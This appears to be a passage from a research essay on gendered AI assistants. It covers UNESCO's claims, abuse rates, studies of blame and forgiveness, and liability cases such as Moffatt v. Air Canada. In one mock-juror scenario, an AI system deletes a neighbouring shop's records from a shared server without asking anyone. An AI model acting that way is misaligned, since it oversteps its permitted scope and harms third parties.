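The first claim was broadly right in 2019. Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director for gender equality, later put the share of assistants with female voices, names and personas at over 90 percent in CAIM's *Can artificial intelligence be unbiased?* (2024). Siri, however, used a male voice in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French, according to The Herald's *AI assistants reinforce subservient gender cliches says UN report*. TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN* quotes UNESCO as counting Google Assistant among products that were female in both name and voice, though "Google Assistant" is not a woman's name.

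The defaults have since changed, but unevenly. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* compared the four main US assistants in 2020. By then, Google assigned its assistant's voice at random and named the voices after colours. Microsoft had added a male voice for Cortana but kept the female one as the default. Alexa's only full voice was still female. Siri offered both male and female voices in 34 of its 41 language settings and defaulted to the female one in about 27 of those 34, including US English. When asked about its gender, Siri replied that it had none.

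According to Lima and Morisseau's *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025), Apple dropped Siri's default female voice in 2021, and Amazon wrote into its guidelines that Alexa has no gender. In 2022 Apple added a voice that it announced as gender neutral, but it was available only in US English, according to Costa's *I'm a virtual assistant so I don't have pronouns the way people* (2023). The claim by law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa in UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) that assistants "almost always default to female" is out of date for at least Siri and Google Assistant.

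UNESCO blamed assistants' female voices on the lack of women on technical teams. UN News reports UNESCO's figures for women's share as 12 percent of AI researchers and 6 percent of software developers, though the Brookings researchers put women at about 19 percent of US software developers. A lack of women might explain why nobody objected to a female default, but not why anyone chose it.

The companies argue that customers liked female voices better, but the evidence for this is thin. TechYes repeats a Business Insider report that Amazon picked a female-sounding voice for Alexa because of its market research. Academic work suggests that preferences are more mixed. A researcher who co-authored a 2021 experiment on voice pitch told National Geographic that reactions to a gendered voice seem to depend on the listener's age and gender, and on what the listener thinks the assistant is for.

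A game played for money also gives little support to a general preference for female assistants. In Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, players searched 35 cards for prizes of 40, 24 and 10 tokens, with the 10-token card always visible. They could pay to search themselves, with a chance at the 40 tokens, or have an assistant search for free. The assistant never found more than the 24-token card, and it took the 10-token card when its search failed.

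A good assistant succeeded 80 percent of the time and was worth 21.2 tokens on average, while a poor one succeeded 60 percent of the time and was worth 18.4. A player searching alone could expect 19 at best, so the right choice was to use the good assistant and avoid the poor one. The researchers signalled the assistant's gender only by giving it a man's name, a woman's name or no name, which should have made no difference to that choice.

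Yet players used the good virtual assistant less often when it had a gendered name than when it had none. They used the poor one less often when it had a man's name, and about equally often when it had a woman's name or no name. A woman's name led to more use than a man's name only for the poor assistant, and never to more use than no name. The names affected only the women who played. Amazon's research may still have been sound, because Amazon was choosing a voice rather than a name on a screen. But the game's results suggest that a company could avoid a male assistant's disadvantage without making the assistant female.

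### How assistants answered insults

In 2017 the journalist Leah Fessler tested how the four main assistants responded to sexual comments and insults, and published the replies in Quartz. The Brookings researchers repeated the test in July 2020. These are the replies to "You're a bitch":

| Assistant | 2017 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could"; "There's no need for that" | "I won't respond to that" |
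| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" |
| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A dismissive noise |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" |

The 2017 column partly supports UNESCO. Siri's blush and Alexa's thanks are clearly submissive, but Cortana's reply and Siri's alternative line are closer to rebukes. By 2020 all four assistants deflected the insult, though they were less consistent with other remarks. Alexa and Google Assistant still thanked users for "You're pretty", and Google Assistant answered "You're a naughty girl" by looking up a Beyoncé song.

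Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, computer scientists at Heriot-Watt University, ran a larger test for *#MeToo* (2018). They wrote 35 prompts based on real customers' messages and collected 689 replies from commercial assistants, older chatbots and systems that had learned from conversation data. The commercial assistants mostly gave no answer, offered search results or said that they did not know. They tended to play along with questions such as "Are you gay?" and to disengage as the messages became more offensive. Siri most often told off users who insulted it. "Evasive" describes these replies better than "submissive", at least for the insults.

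Their follow-up, *Let's Change the Subject* (2019), asked 472 online workers how acceptable different replies would be in a workplace. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusal scored highest (0.48), followed by no answer (0.45). Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest (both 0.34). Men and women ranked the replies similarly, but people aged 45 and over objected far more to jokes than younger people did. Commercial assistants seldom refused politely. Cortana did so 17 percent of the time and Alexa 2 percent. "I don't know" tied for third place with telling the user off, so the raters considered the line that Apple used to replace Siri's blush one of the better options.

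One result complicates UNESCO's idea that developers code their own biases into assistants. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a system on Reddit conversations after filtering out swear words, yet 44 percent of its replies to the abusive prompts still came across as flirtatious. When told "I love watching porn", it asked to hear more. The researchers concluded that the problem was less biased data than how people interpret an innocent sentence after a sexual remark. Software that generates its replies can therefore sound coy even if nobody wrote a coy line, whereas somebody at Apple approved Siri's line about blushing.

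### How common is the abuse?

*I'd Blush if I Could* includes the often-quoted figure that at least 5 percent of messages to assistants are sexually explicit. The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias* attributes the figure to Robin Labs, a company that develops assistants, so it is a company's count of its own traffic rather than a research finding.

Independent estimates are similar but count conversations instead. Cercas Curry and Rieser took part in a university chatbot competition in which real customers in the United States used the chatbots. In 2018 they estimated that about 4 percent of 360,000 conversations included sexually explicit messages. In 2019 they estimated that about 5 percent of 600,000 conversations included abuse, most of it sexual. They searched for keywords, and their filter missed 22 percent of the profanity in a hand-checked sample,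 so the true figures may be slightly higher. Because a conversation contains many messages, 5 percent of conversations could mean far fewer than 5 percent of messages.

Other estimates are much higher. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite earlier reports of 11 and 30 percent, and UTS cites one study with a range of 10 to 44 percent and another with a maximum of 50 percent. UTS also reports that the female-presenting chatbot of the Brazilian bank Bradesco received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year, but the rate can't be calculated without the total number of messages.

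None of these figures shows that gender is the reason. As evidence that it is, people usually cite a comparison that UTS attributes to "one 2023 experiment", in which 18 percent of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10 percent for a male agent and 2 percent for a genderless robot. UTS does not name the researchers, give the number of users or explain what counted as a sexual interaction, so the percentages are weaker evidence than their precision suggests.

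The direction of the effect is better supported. Sheryl Brahnam and Antonella De Angeli (2012), in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, found that female-presenting chatbots attracted more sexual attention and more swearing than male-presenting ones. *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents* describes one of them, Kathy, which also received more comments on its looks than a chatbot with a masculine avatar. If people could choose which chatbot to talk to, some may have picked Kathy because they wanted that kind of conversation, which would make its gender seem to affect other users more than it did. In the UTS comparison, the male agent also drew five times as much sexual talk as the genderless robot, so having any gender may matter, as well as having a female one.

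### Does it carry over to women?

UNESCO's most serious claim is that assistants affect how users behave after they put the phone down. Corat told UN News that assistants' "hardwired subservience" influences how people speak to female voices. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor whom the Brookings researchers quote, had similarly argued in 2018 that assistants teach people, especially children, that women and girls are there to "respond on demand".

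Cercas Curry and Rieser took this carry-over as a reason to discourage abuse, and pointed to research on violent video games as a parallel. Lima and Morisseau use the same parallel to argue the opposite, because researchers have since largely revised the view that games make people violent. They see little evidence that people treat others as they treat their assistants. In a study they mention, people who abused robots were also more abusive in their ordinary tweets, but the researchers attributed this to those people being generally antisocial, not to an effect of the robots. Many insults may also be playful; Amazon customers can, for example, download add-ons that make Alexa insult them.

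Lima and Morisseau also object that nobody outside the companies knows how often users insult assistants, since the conversations are private. That is too broad, because the 4 percent estimate in Cercas Curry and Rieser's 2018 paper came from real customers, although Lima and Morisseau cite the paper as an example of a test with messages that researchers wrote. The objection holds for Siri and for Alexa's ordinary functions, whose logs Apple and Amazon do not publish.

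Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* describes an experiment by Sepideh Bazazi, Jurgis Karpus and Taha Yasseri, who had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers labelled the partners as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral, and found that existing gender biases extended to the AI partners. This supports the part of UNESCO's argument that says people treat a female assistant somewhat like a woman, but not the part that says the assistant in turn affects how people treat women.

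Yang and colleagues tested that in a second experiment. Players first used a virtual assistant that had a male or female name and was either good or poor at the task. They then chose a man or a woman as their human assistant for another round. The researchers found only limited carry-over, mainly against men. Players were less likely to pick a man after using a poor male-named assistant. The effect appeared mostly among women, and male players' choices did not change significantly.

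This experiment is the most direct evidence available, and it gives UNESCO's claim little support. But the players chose whom to use and never spoke to anyone, so the experiment could not detect a change in manners. A short game also cannot show how years of giving orders to Alexa might affect people, especially children.

Lima and Morisseau think harm is plausible when other people are listening. Listeners may take insults to a female-voiced smart speaker as jokes about women, and the paper cites an experiment in which men with hostile views of women were more willing to defend the existing inequality between the sexes after hearing sexist jokes. However, Lima and Morisseau are wary of having the assistant object to the abuse. In March 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an Alexa add-on that answers abuse by explaining why it is sexist. Lima and Morisseau expect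 some users to resent the lecture and hold their views more firmly, though they had no data on how users reacted.

### "The face of glitches and errors"

UNESCO's case against female assistants includes a claim about errors, which received less attention than the one about manners. SBS's *Hardwired subservience* quotes it alongside a complaint that the female persona has to refer difficult questions to a higher, "often male", authority.

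As a description, UNESCO's claim follows from the female defaults, since an assistant with a woman's voice reports every failure in that voice. Google Assistant's 2017 reply to an insult, "My apologies, I don't understand", is also what a user would expect to hear after a failed request. UNESCO held that mostly male teams build these products, so its complaint seems to be that people associate the embarrassment of men's mistakes with a woman's voice.

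West and colleagues did not test the much stronger claim that users therefore blame women more, or blame the maker less. The delegation game comes closest to testing it. In that game, a poor assistant with a man's name hurt men's prospects more than a poor one with a woman's name hurt women's. But the players had no company to blame, and choosing a different assistant isn't the same as finding one at fault. Experiments in which male and female assistants make the same mistake are more relevant.

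Events since 2017 are also evidence against the idea that a female persona protects its maker from blame. Users directed their insults at Siri and Alexa, but when journalists published the replies, the public blamed the companies for writing them. Lima and Morisseau credit that outrage, which began two years before UNESCO's publication, with pushing the companies to rewrite the replies. Critics could blame Apple for Siri's "I'd blush if I could" because they saw it as scripted. A customer who gets a wrong answer from the same voice has no script to read and may find it harder to tell whose mistake it was.

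## Are female assistants blamed or forgiven differently from male ones?

The clearest test would have the same assistant make the same mistake in a female, male or gender-neutral voice, then ask people to rate separately how much blame the assistant and its maker deserve. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so UNESCO's complaint that female assistants become "the face of glitches and errors" remains a hypothesis as far as blame is concerned. The closest studies changed an assistant's gender and measured satisfaction, warmth, liking, forgiveness or cooperation.

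Research on how people judge men and women suggests that users might treat a female assistant either more leniently or more harshly than a male one. *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) cites studies in which people more readily saw men as moral agents, who can deserve blame, and women as moral patients, who deserve protection. This could make users more lenient with a female assistant. They might be harsher because they expect more help and kindness from it.

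### The duty to be helpful

Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that users will be harder on female assistants. Both are philosophers, and they ran no experiment of their own. They start from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which shifted the debate about responsibility from free will to how people treat each other. In this view, people express blame through "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, which make a demand of the person they blame. If someone steps on your foot, you expect an apology and resent not getting one.

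Stedtler and Leventi object that this picture assumes people are equals. In unequal relationships, they say, people often resent someone for stepping out of a social role, even when that person has done nothing morally wrong. They illustrate the difference between social and moral rules with Huckleberry Finn, who is expected to return his friend Jim to slavery but feels that doing so would be wrong.

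Many assistants have a woman's voice and do work traditionally expected of women, such as keeping the shopping list and soothing annoyed customers. If users bring those expectations to the assistant, they will see an error as a failure to care and resent it more than the same error from a machine without that role. In the path model, gender would then affect whether people think the assistant should have prevented the harm.

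Stedtler and Leventi extend the argument to people near a robot. If the robot gets stuck, onlookers may fault a woman who walks past for not helping, but they would praise a man who stops to help for doing more than expected.

*The Smart Wife*, a book by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, collects journalists' descriptions of malfunctioning assistants. The journalists called Alexa "manic" and "hysterical", and said that the version of Cortana in the Halo video games was in "bitch mode". These descriptions show how easily writers use sexist insults when a female assistant goes wrong, but not that the journalists found more fault with Alexa than they would have with a male assistant, which they might have called "unhinged" instead.

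In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Stedtler and Leventi also cite, people were more willing to engage with a service robot whose gender matched the stereotype of its job, but the effect reversed once the robot made errors. Stedtler and Leventi's argument would predict this reversal for a female robot in a job that people associate with women. The reversal would also predict a penalty for a male robot that failed in a job associated with men, so the penalty may come from failing in an expected role and not from being female.

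### How one bad act changes an opinion of a woman

Psychologists have found a related pattern in judgments of people. *Moral Goodness is Gendered* reports studies with a total of 5,376 US participants and concludes that people think of women as morally better than men. In one study, participants repeatedly chose which of two grainy faces looked like a morally good person. The researchers averaged the chosen faces into one, and 99 percent of a second group took it for a woman's.

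In the study most relevant to blame, 1,604 participants each rated how morally good the average man or the average woman is, from 0 to 100. They rated the person again after learning that he or she had done something wrong, such as stealing from a coffee shop's tip jar. The woman's rating fell by 34.3 points and the man's by 28.5, a small effect (*d* = 0.25). Women lowered their rating of the woman more than men did.

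The woman started 8.5 points higher, however, so although her rating fell more after the bad act, it was still about 2.6 points above the man's. Her higher starting rating also had more room to fall.

This result is weak evidence about how people blame female assistants. A character rating covers the whole person, while blame is for a particular act, so someone could think that a theft reveals more about a woman than about a man and still blame both equally. The studies also included no machines. In one of them, participants rated the average woman as morally better than the average man, but their ratings of male and female fictional characters did not reliably differ. An assistant with an invented name and backstory is arguably closer to a fictional character than to the average woman, so people may not hold it to the higher standard.

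### After a chatbot's mistake

Marketing researchers have come closest to studying a real complaint. *Recovering customer satisfaction after a chatbot service failure* (Rese and Witthohn, 2025) reports an experiment from early 2023 in which 300 people in Germany read a customer's chat with a mobile phone company's chatbot. The chatbot was Klara, with a female cartoon avatar; Klaas, with a male one; or Klaro, with an avatar intended to be neutral. It recommended a contract with far too much data and then failed to understand the customer's reply. In one version, it found the right contract after the customer rephrased the request. In the other, it asked for an invoice and never solved the problem.

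Readers rated the female chatbot, Klara, as warmer than the male one, Klaas (4.53 against 4.09 out of 7). The difference came mostly from chats in which the problem stayed unsolved, where Klaas scored 0.58 points below Klara and 0.48 below the neutral Klaro. When the chatbot solved the problem, the three did not differ reliably in warmth. Competence ratings did not differ reliably in either case. So a man's name and face may have made the chatbot seem less warm after a failure, while a woman's name and face did not make it seem warmer than a neutral design.

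Even this result is uncertain, because the test of whether gender changed the effect of the failure was not significant (*p* = .29), and Rese and Witthohn list that hypothesis as unsupported. With about 50 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation between two groups. Readers also rated the "neutral" Klaro as somewhat male (3.2 on a scale from 1, male, to 7, female).

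Rese and Witthohn write that the male chatbot, Klaas, is seen as less warm "and is more blamed", but they didn't ask participants about blame. Warmth is an impression of how friendly, sincere and well-meaning someone is, and it doesn't determine whom people blame. A customer might find Klaas cold but hold the phone company responsible for his useless answer. Warmth could still affect blame when a harm looks deliberate, because people consider an agent's reasons, but hardly anyone would suspect a chatbot of misreading a phone contract on purpose.

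Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of blame. A passenger can be dissatisfied with a snow-delayed flight without blaming anyone. Satisfaction with the chatbot averaged 5.22 out of 7 when it solved the problem and 1.81 when it did not, so customers seem to have judged mainly whether they got what they wanted. These averages don't show whom customers held responsible when the problem went unsolved.

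### Who apologises better?

*Untouchable them* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found, in a laboratory study and a field study with 826 participants, that angry customers were more satisfied with female chatbots than with male ones after a failure. But male chatbots raised satisfaction more when they apologised, while female chatbots did better when they expressed appreciation to the customer.

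Ding, Guo and Liu (2025), in *The influence of an additional robot apology and robot gender*, found the opposite about apologies in five experiments with 1,099 participants. After a human employee failed a customer and apologised, a service robot apologised too. The extra apology made customers more forgiving and more satisfied. It worked better from a female robot than from a male or genderless one, whether the failure was mild or severe, and the difference was larger when the company offered no compensation.

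The results may differ because of who made the mistake. The chatbots in Liang and colleagues' studies were responding to anger about a failed service, so an apology from them sounds like an admission of fault. The robots in Ding and colleagues' experiments were apologising for somebody else, which sounds more like sympathy. People may value sympathy more from a female voice and an admission more from a male one, because they don't expect a male voice to admit fault as often. This is a guess, because the studies also used different products and kinds of customers.

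Forgiveness is more closely related to blame than satisfaction is, since people only forgive what they think someone did wrong. But in these experiments the employee, not the robot, had done wrong. The experiments show that a female robot can help a company win forgiveness for one of its employees. This suggests that the robot's female persona helps by making the company look kinder, and that the robot can do this without taking any of the blame.

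Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, tested voices in real conversations. They asked 40 people, 21 women and 19 men, to order shopping through a smart speaker while an experimenter behind a partition secretly chose its replies. Each person used six assistants with neutral names such as Dot and Cloud, two with a feminine voice, two with a masculine voice and two with an ambiguous one. Every assistant once confused two words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower", and got the item right on the second attempt. It then either apologised or offered a $10 credit.

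The gender of the voice did not reliably affect people's satisfaction with how the error was handled. They were slightly more satisfied with the credit than with the apology (4.47 against 4.22 out of 5). They rated the feminine voice as more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83), the reverse of what Mahmood and Huang had predicted from stereotypes. Every assistant fixed its mistake, so the lack of a difference in satisfaction agrees with Rese and Witthohn's finding that Klaas fared no worse than Klara once the problem was solved. With 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

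Mahmood and Huang also report that men "preferred" feminine assistants that apologised, and Stedtler and Leventi repeat this. The evidence is a count of smiles, nods, frowns and gestures on video. Men made 1.47 such reactions on average to an apologising feminine voice and 0.61 to an apologising masculine one. Mahmood and Huang acknowledge that the reactions could be positive or negative, and one man threw up his hands in confusion, so the higher count may not show a preference.

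The difference in wording between the two replies might matter more for blame than the voice. The apology included the words "I confused the items", which puts the assistant at fault. The offer of a credit referred to "future purchases with us", which brings in a company. Mahmood and Huang did not ask people whom they blamed, so it is unknown whether the wording had any effect.

### When the assistant has authority

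The chatbots, robots and speakers in these experiments served users, but a female persona seems to do worse when the AI has power over people. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), participants judged managers labelled as male or female and as human or AI after an award was decided. Participants' opinions of male managers improved more after good outcomes. Their opinions of female managers, especially female AI managers, fell the most after bad ones.

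The participants rated trust, competence, fairness and willingness to work with the manager again. Fairness is closer to a moral judgment than satisfaction is, because an unfair manager has done something wrong, while an unsatisfying chatbot may only have been useless. But people can call an outcome unfair without deciding whether the manager, the rules or the employer is at fault.

This result fits the idea that people punish a female figure for stepping outside a helper's role. That idea would also explain why a female persona does fairly well in customer service, where a mistake is easier to excuse from someone who is trying to help. But no experiment has put the same AI in both roles, so the difference between the chatbots and the managers could come from how the researchers measured people's reactions.

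An assistant can also step outside the helper's role by refusing an order. Jackson and colleagues showed 118 Americans videos of a small robot that had taught two people to play the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot responded with either a mild question, "Are you sure that you should be asking me to do that?", or a rebuke that called the request wrong.

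Half of the participants saw a robot called Bob, with a male voice and blue subtitles, and the others saw the same robot as Alice, with a female voice and pink subtitles. Men tended to like Bob more after a rebuke and Alice less. The overall pattern was statistically significant (*p* = .002), but no direct comparison between two averages was. Women showed no such preference for Bob and tended to prefer the robot when it refused a person of its own gender.

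Participants also thought the robot was too polite when it refused a man. After the wallet request, they found it less harsh towards a man than towards a woman, although this result depended on which statistical correction the researchers used. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people saw the woman as less deserving of a telling-off. If they are right, this leniency was towards the human who had behaved badly, and is separate from any effect of the robot's own gender.

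The experiment measured how likeable, harsh, direct and polite the robot seemed. It did not test blame, because the robot had done nothing wrong. Some men may dislike a female robot for being right in a firm voice, but that is different from blaming it for an error. The study also divided participants by their own gender, the robot's and the requester's, which left about 15 people in each combination, so its more complex results may not hold up in a larger sample.

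Two other studies had similar results. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study in which adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions but liked a male robot more for doing the same. Jackson and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people found domineering behaviour less friendly from a computer with a female voice than from one with a male voice. Together, the three studies make it fairly plausible that people like assertiveness less from a female machine. But they concern how pleasant a machine seems, so they provide little evidence about who gets blamed when an assistant gives a confident wrong answer.

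### Whom people exploit and whom they distrust

Games played for points measure how people treat an assistant rather than their stated opinions of it. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) reports the full results of a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with gendered partners. In each round, the 402 participants knew only their partner's gender label, one of four, and whether the partner was a human or an AI, as shown by an icon and a line of text. Each player chose to "go team" or "go solo" and predicted the partner's choice.

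Players' predictions separate two reasons for going solo. Solo players who expected their partner to cooperate were exploiting it, while those who expected their partner to go solo too were acting out of distrust. The table shows all choices against female and male partners, with human and AI partners combined, calculated from the percentages that Bazazi and colleagues published.

| Player's choice and expectation | Female partner | Male partner |
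|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, expecting cooperation | 53% | 29% |
| Went solo, expecting cooperation (exploitation) | 20% | 11% |
| Went solo, expecting the partner to go solo (distrust) | 21% | 49% |
| Cooperated, expecting the partner to go solo | 6% | 11% |

Players exploited female partners almost twice as often as male ones, and distrusted male partners more than twice as often as female ones. Bazazi and colleagues found much the same pattern among AI partners alone. Players exploited female AI partners most often.

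But players expected a female partner to cooperate 73 percent of the time and a male partner only 40 percent of the time. Among the players who expected cooperation, about 28 percent went solo whether the partner was female or male. In these figures, which combine human and AI partners, players were no more willing to exploit a female partner they trusted than a male one, but they had more chances to exploit female partners because they trusted them more often. The result might differ for AI partners alone, because players were readier to exploit AI in general. Exploitation accounted for 41 percent of the solo choices against AI and 30 percent of those against humans.

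There is only weak evidence that gender matters *more* when the partner is an AI. Players cooperated less with a female AI than with a female human (*p* = .038), but this was one of four such comparisons, and a test across all four genders found no difference between human and AI partners (*p* = .49). According to the paper's summary, players distrusted male AI partners more than male humans, but according to its results section, distrust was most frequent against male humans.

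Players in the game choose whether to cooperate before the partner has done anything, so their choices don't measure blame. The game does support one premise of Stedtler and Leventi's argument, that people expect a partner with a female label to be cooperative, even when the label is only an icon next to the words "AI bot". It doesn't show whether they resent that partner more for letting them down. Researchers could test this with the same game by having the female-labeled partner betray the player and then asking how much blame it deserves.

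### What may still be inferred about blame

Gender could also affect blame indirectly, by changing how much of a mind people see in an assistant. Stedtler and Leventi cite studies in which people rated male robots higher for agency and female ones higher for emotional intelligence. Gray and colleagues linked agency to deserved punishment, so people might blame a male assistant more. However, perceived agency has predicted blame poorly in experiments with machines.

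It also isn't clear which gender makes a machine seem more human. Mahmood and Huang's participants found the feminine voice more human-like than the masculine one (3.36 against 2.96 out of 5). Rese and Witthohn found no such difference between Klara and Klaas. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of experiments with humanoid robots, describes one in which people saw a male robot as more human-like and more alive than a female one. In another, a robot's gender had no effect on trust, and in a third, a female robot collected more donations than a male one.

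The user's own gender has a somewhat more consistent effect. Women seem to be more lenient towards machines than men are, whatever the machine's gender:

- In a team task by Lei and Rau, which Stedtler and Leventi describe, women gave a robot less blame and more credit than men did. This is one of the few results here that measured blame.
- Women in Rese and Witthohn's study tended to rate the failing chatbot as more competent than men did.
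- In Mahmood and Huang's study, men interrupted the assistant during its mistake about twice as often as women (19.8 against 9.6 percent of the time), regardless of its voice.
- Male players in Bazazi and colleagues' game cooperated less with AI partners than with humans (43 against 48 percent), while female players treated both about the same.

An experiment on gendered assistants would need similar numbers of men and women in every group. Otherwise, a difference between male and female participants could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant's voice. Rese and Witthohn's sample, for example, had more women than men.

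None of these studies measured how much people blamed the maker. Stedtler and Leventi think that the manufacturer or designer is often the right one to blame when a robot fails, and that people lose sight of this because the robot presents itself as a separate entity. They build on the philosopher Dina Babushkina's argument that a robot in such cases is only a placeholder for the responsible person, adding that users fill the placeholder with ideas about the kind of person the robot resembles. If so, the ideas users attach to a woman's voice might affect how easily they see the company, rather than the assistant, as responsible, but Stedtler and Leventi cite no test of this.

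Rese and Witthohn mention earlier findings that customers blame the company when its chatbot fails, and that human-like design can reduce the damage to the company. These findings concern human-like design in general, not gender. A company could therefore benefit from a persona even if customers don't blame the assistant more, much as the company in Ding and colleagues' experiments benefited from a robot's apology.

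Existing results suggest that an experiment on blame would need about 250 people for each voice, or 750 to compare a feminine, a masculine and an ambiguous one. That is enough to reliably detect a *d* of 0.25, the gap between how far people lowered their opinion of a woman and of a man. In Joo's study, an entire persona had only a slightly larger effect on the AI's share of blame, and a gendered voice alone would probably have no more effect than that. The assistant would also have to leave its mistake uncorrected, since Klaas's disadvantage appeared only when the customer's problem stayed unsolved.

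## Where does the blame go when the law cannot blame the AI?

People can blame an assistant in a review or conversation, but they cannot sue it. Courts decide the liability of legal persons, which include human beings and companies but not software. Nguyen and colleagues note that under American tort law, which covers wrongs people can sue over, an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate a victim. Even if a court could rule against Tessa, the victim could not collect any money, because Tessa owns nothing.

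The law determines who can be sued, but it doesn't change whom people blame. Jurors who believe the AI was at fault still have to divide the blame among the parties in the case, and how they divide it affects how much the victim receives.

### An airline that blamed its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, tested whether a company could blame its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline said it would not consider requests made after the trip.

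Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within a week of buying the first ticket. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of the argument, but later accounts, including a BBC article quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), present it as the airline's own words.

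Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Whether a customer got the information from a static page or a chatbot made no difference. In terms of source orientation, the tribunal treated the company as the source of every sentence, regardless of what a customer might have felt while typing.

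The tribunal found that the airline itself had been careless, rather than simply transferring the chatbot's fault to it. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

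The case is a weak test of the airline's argument, because nobody argued it well. An employee represented Air Canada, and Moffatt had no lawyer. The airline also cited its contract terms without submitting them, so Rivers never decided whether they protected it. A better-prepared company might rely on its terms and conditions instead of arguing that its chatbot is independent. The case also provides no evidence about personas, since the decision mentions no name, voice or personality for the chatbot, and Moffatt held the airline responsible throughout.

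### Jurors who blamed the software

Real verdicts don't list the AI as a party, so they can't show how much blame jurors would have given it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as mock jurors. The researchers randomly assigned each person two of four stories, each with a $100,000 loss, a victim, a user, and a company called Z Inc. that had developed and deployed an AI system called GenAIZ:

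- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one with GenAIZ and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software. A scammer uses one of them to trick the influencer's husband into sending money.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gets a diet plan from GenAIZ for a friend and adds his own advice to fast once a week. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor, and ends up in hospital.
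- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to GenAIZ, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix a slow website. It deletes a neighbouring shop's records from their shared server without asking anyone.

The jurors first learned that conduct counts as legal fault only if it lacked reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Next, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 percent again among the other three.

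In the first round, 69 of the 190 jurors who had passed the reading checks on both stories (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors gave it some fault in 97 of 389 individual judgments (25 percent). The rate was about 40 percent for the leaked manuscript and 37 percent for the lost data, but 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the diet. GenAIZ did the damage in the manuscript and data stories. In the kidnapping story nobody knew whether the scammer had used its recording, and in the diet story the man's doctor testified that its plan was safe. Like the participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies, these jurors seem to have responded mainly to what the AI had done.

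Their explanations show two ways of thinking about an AI's fault. One juror gave GenAIZ 65 percent for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Rivers found a similar view remarkable. Another juror gave GenAIZ 35 percent but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

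Jurors mostly divided fault among the humans and the company as the path model predicts. When they saw one party as having a stronger duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if they had assigned the same shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting the size of each share. When a juror gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37 percent of the time.

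### What happened to the AI's fifteen percent

Three jurors gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript. Each assigned 10 percent of the fault to the author, 40 percent to Z Inc., 35 percent to the editor and 15 percent to GenAIZ. When they could not blame GenAIZ, each divided the fault differently. The last column shows what Z Inc. would owe for the $100,000 loss if each defendant paid only its own share.

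| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Deployer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Second round, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 |
| Second round, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 |
| Second round, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 |

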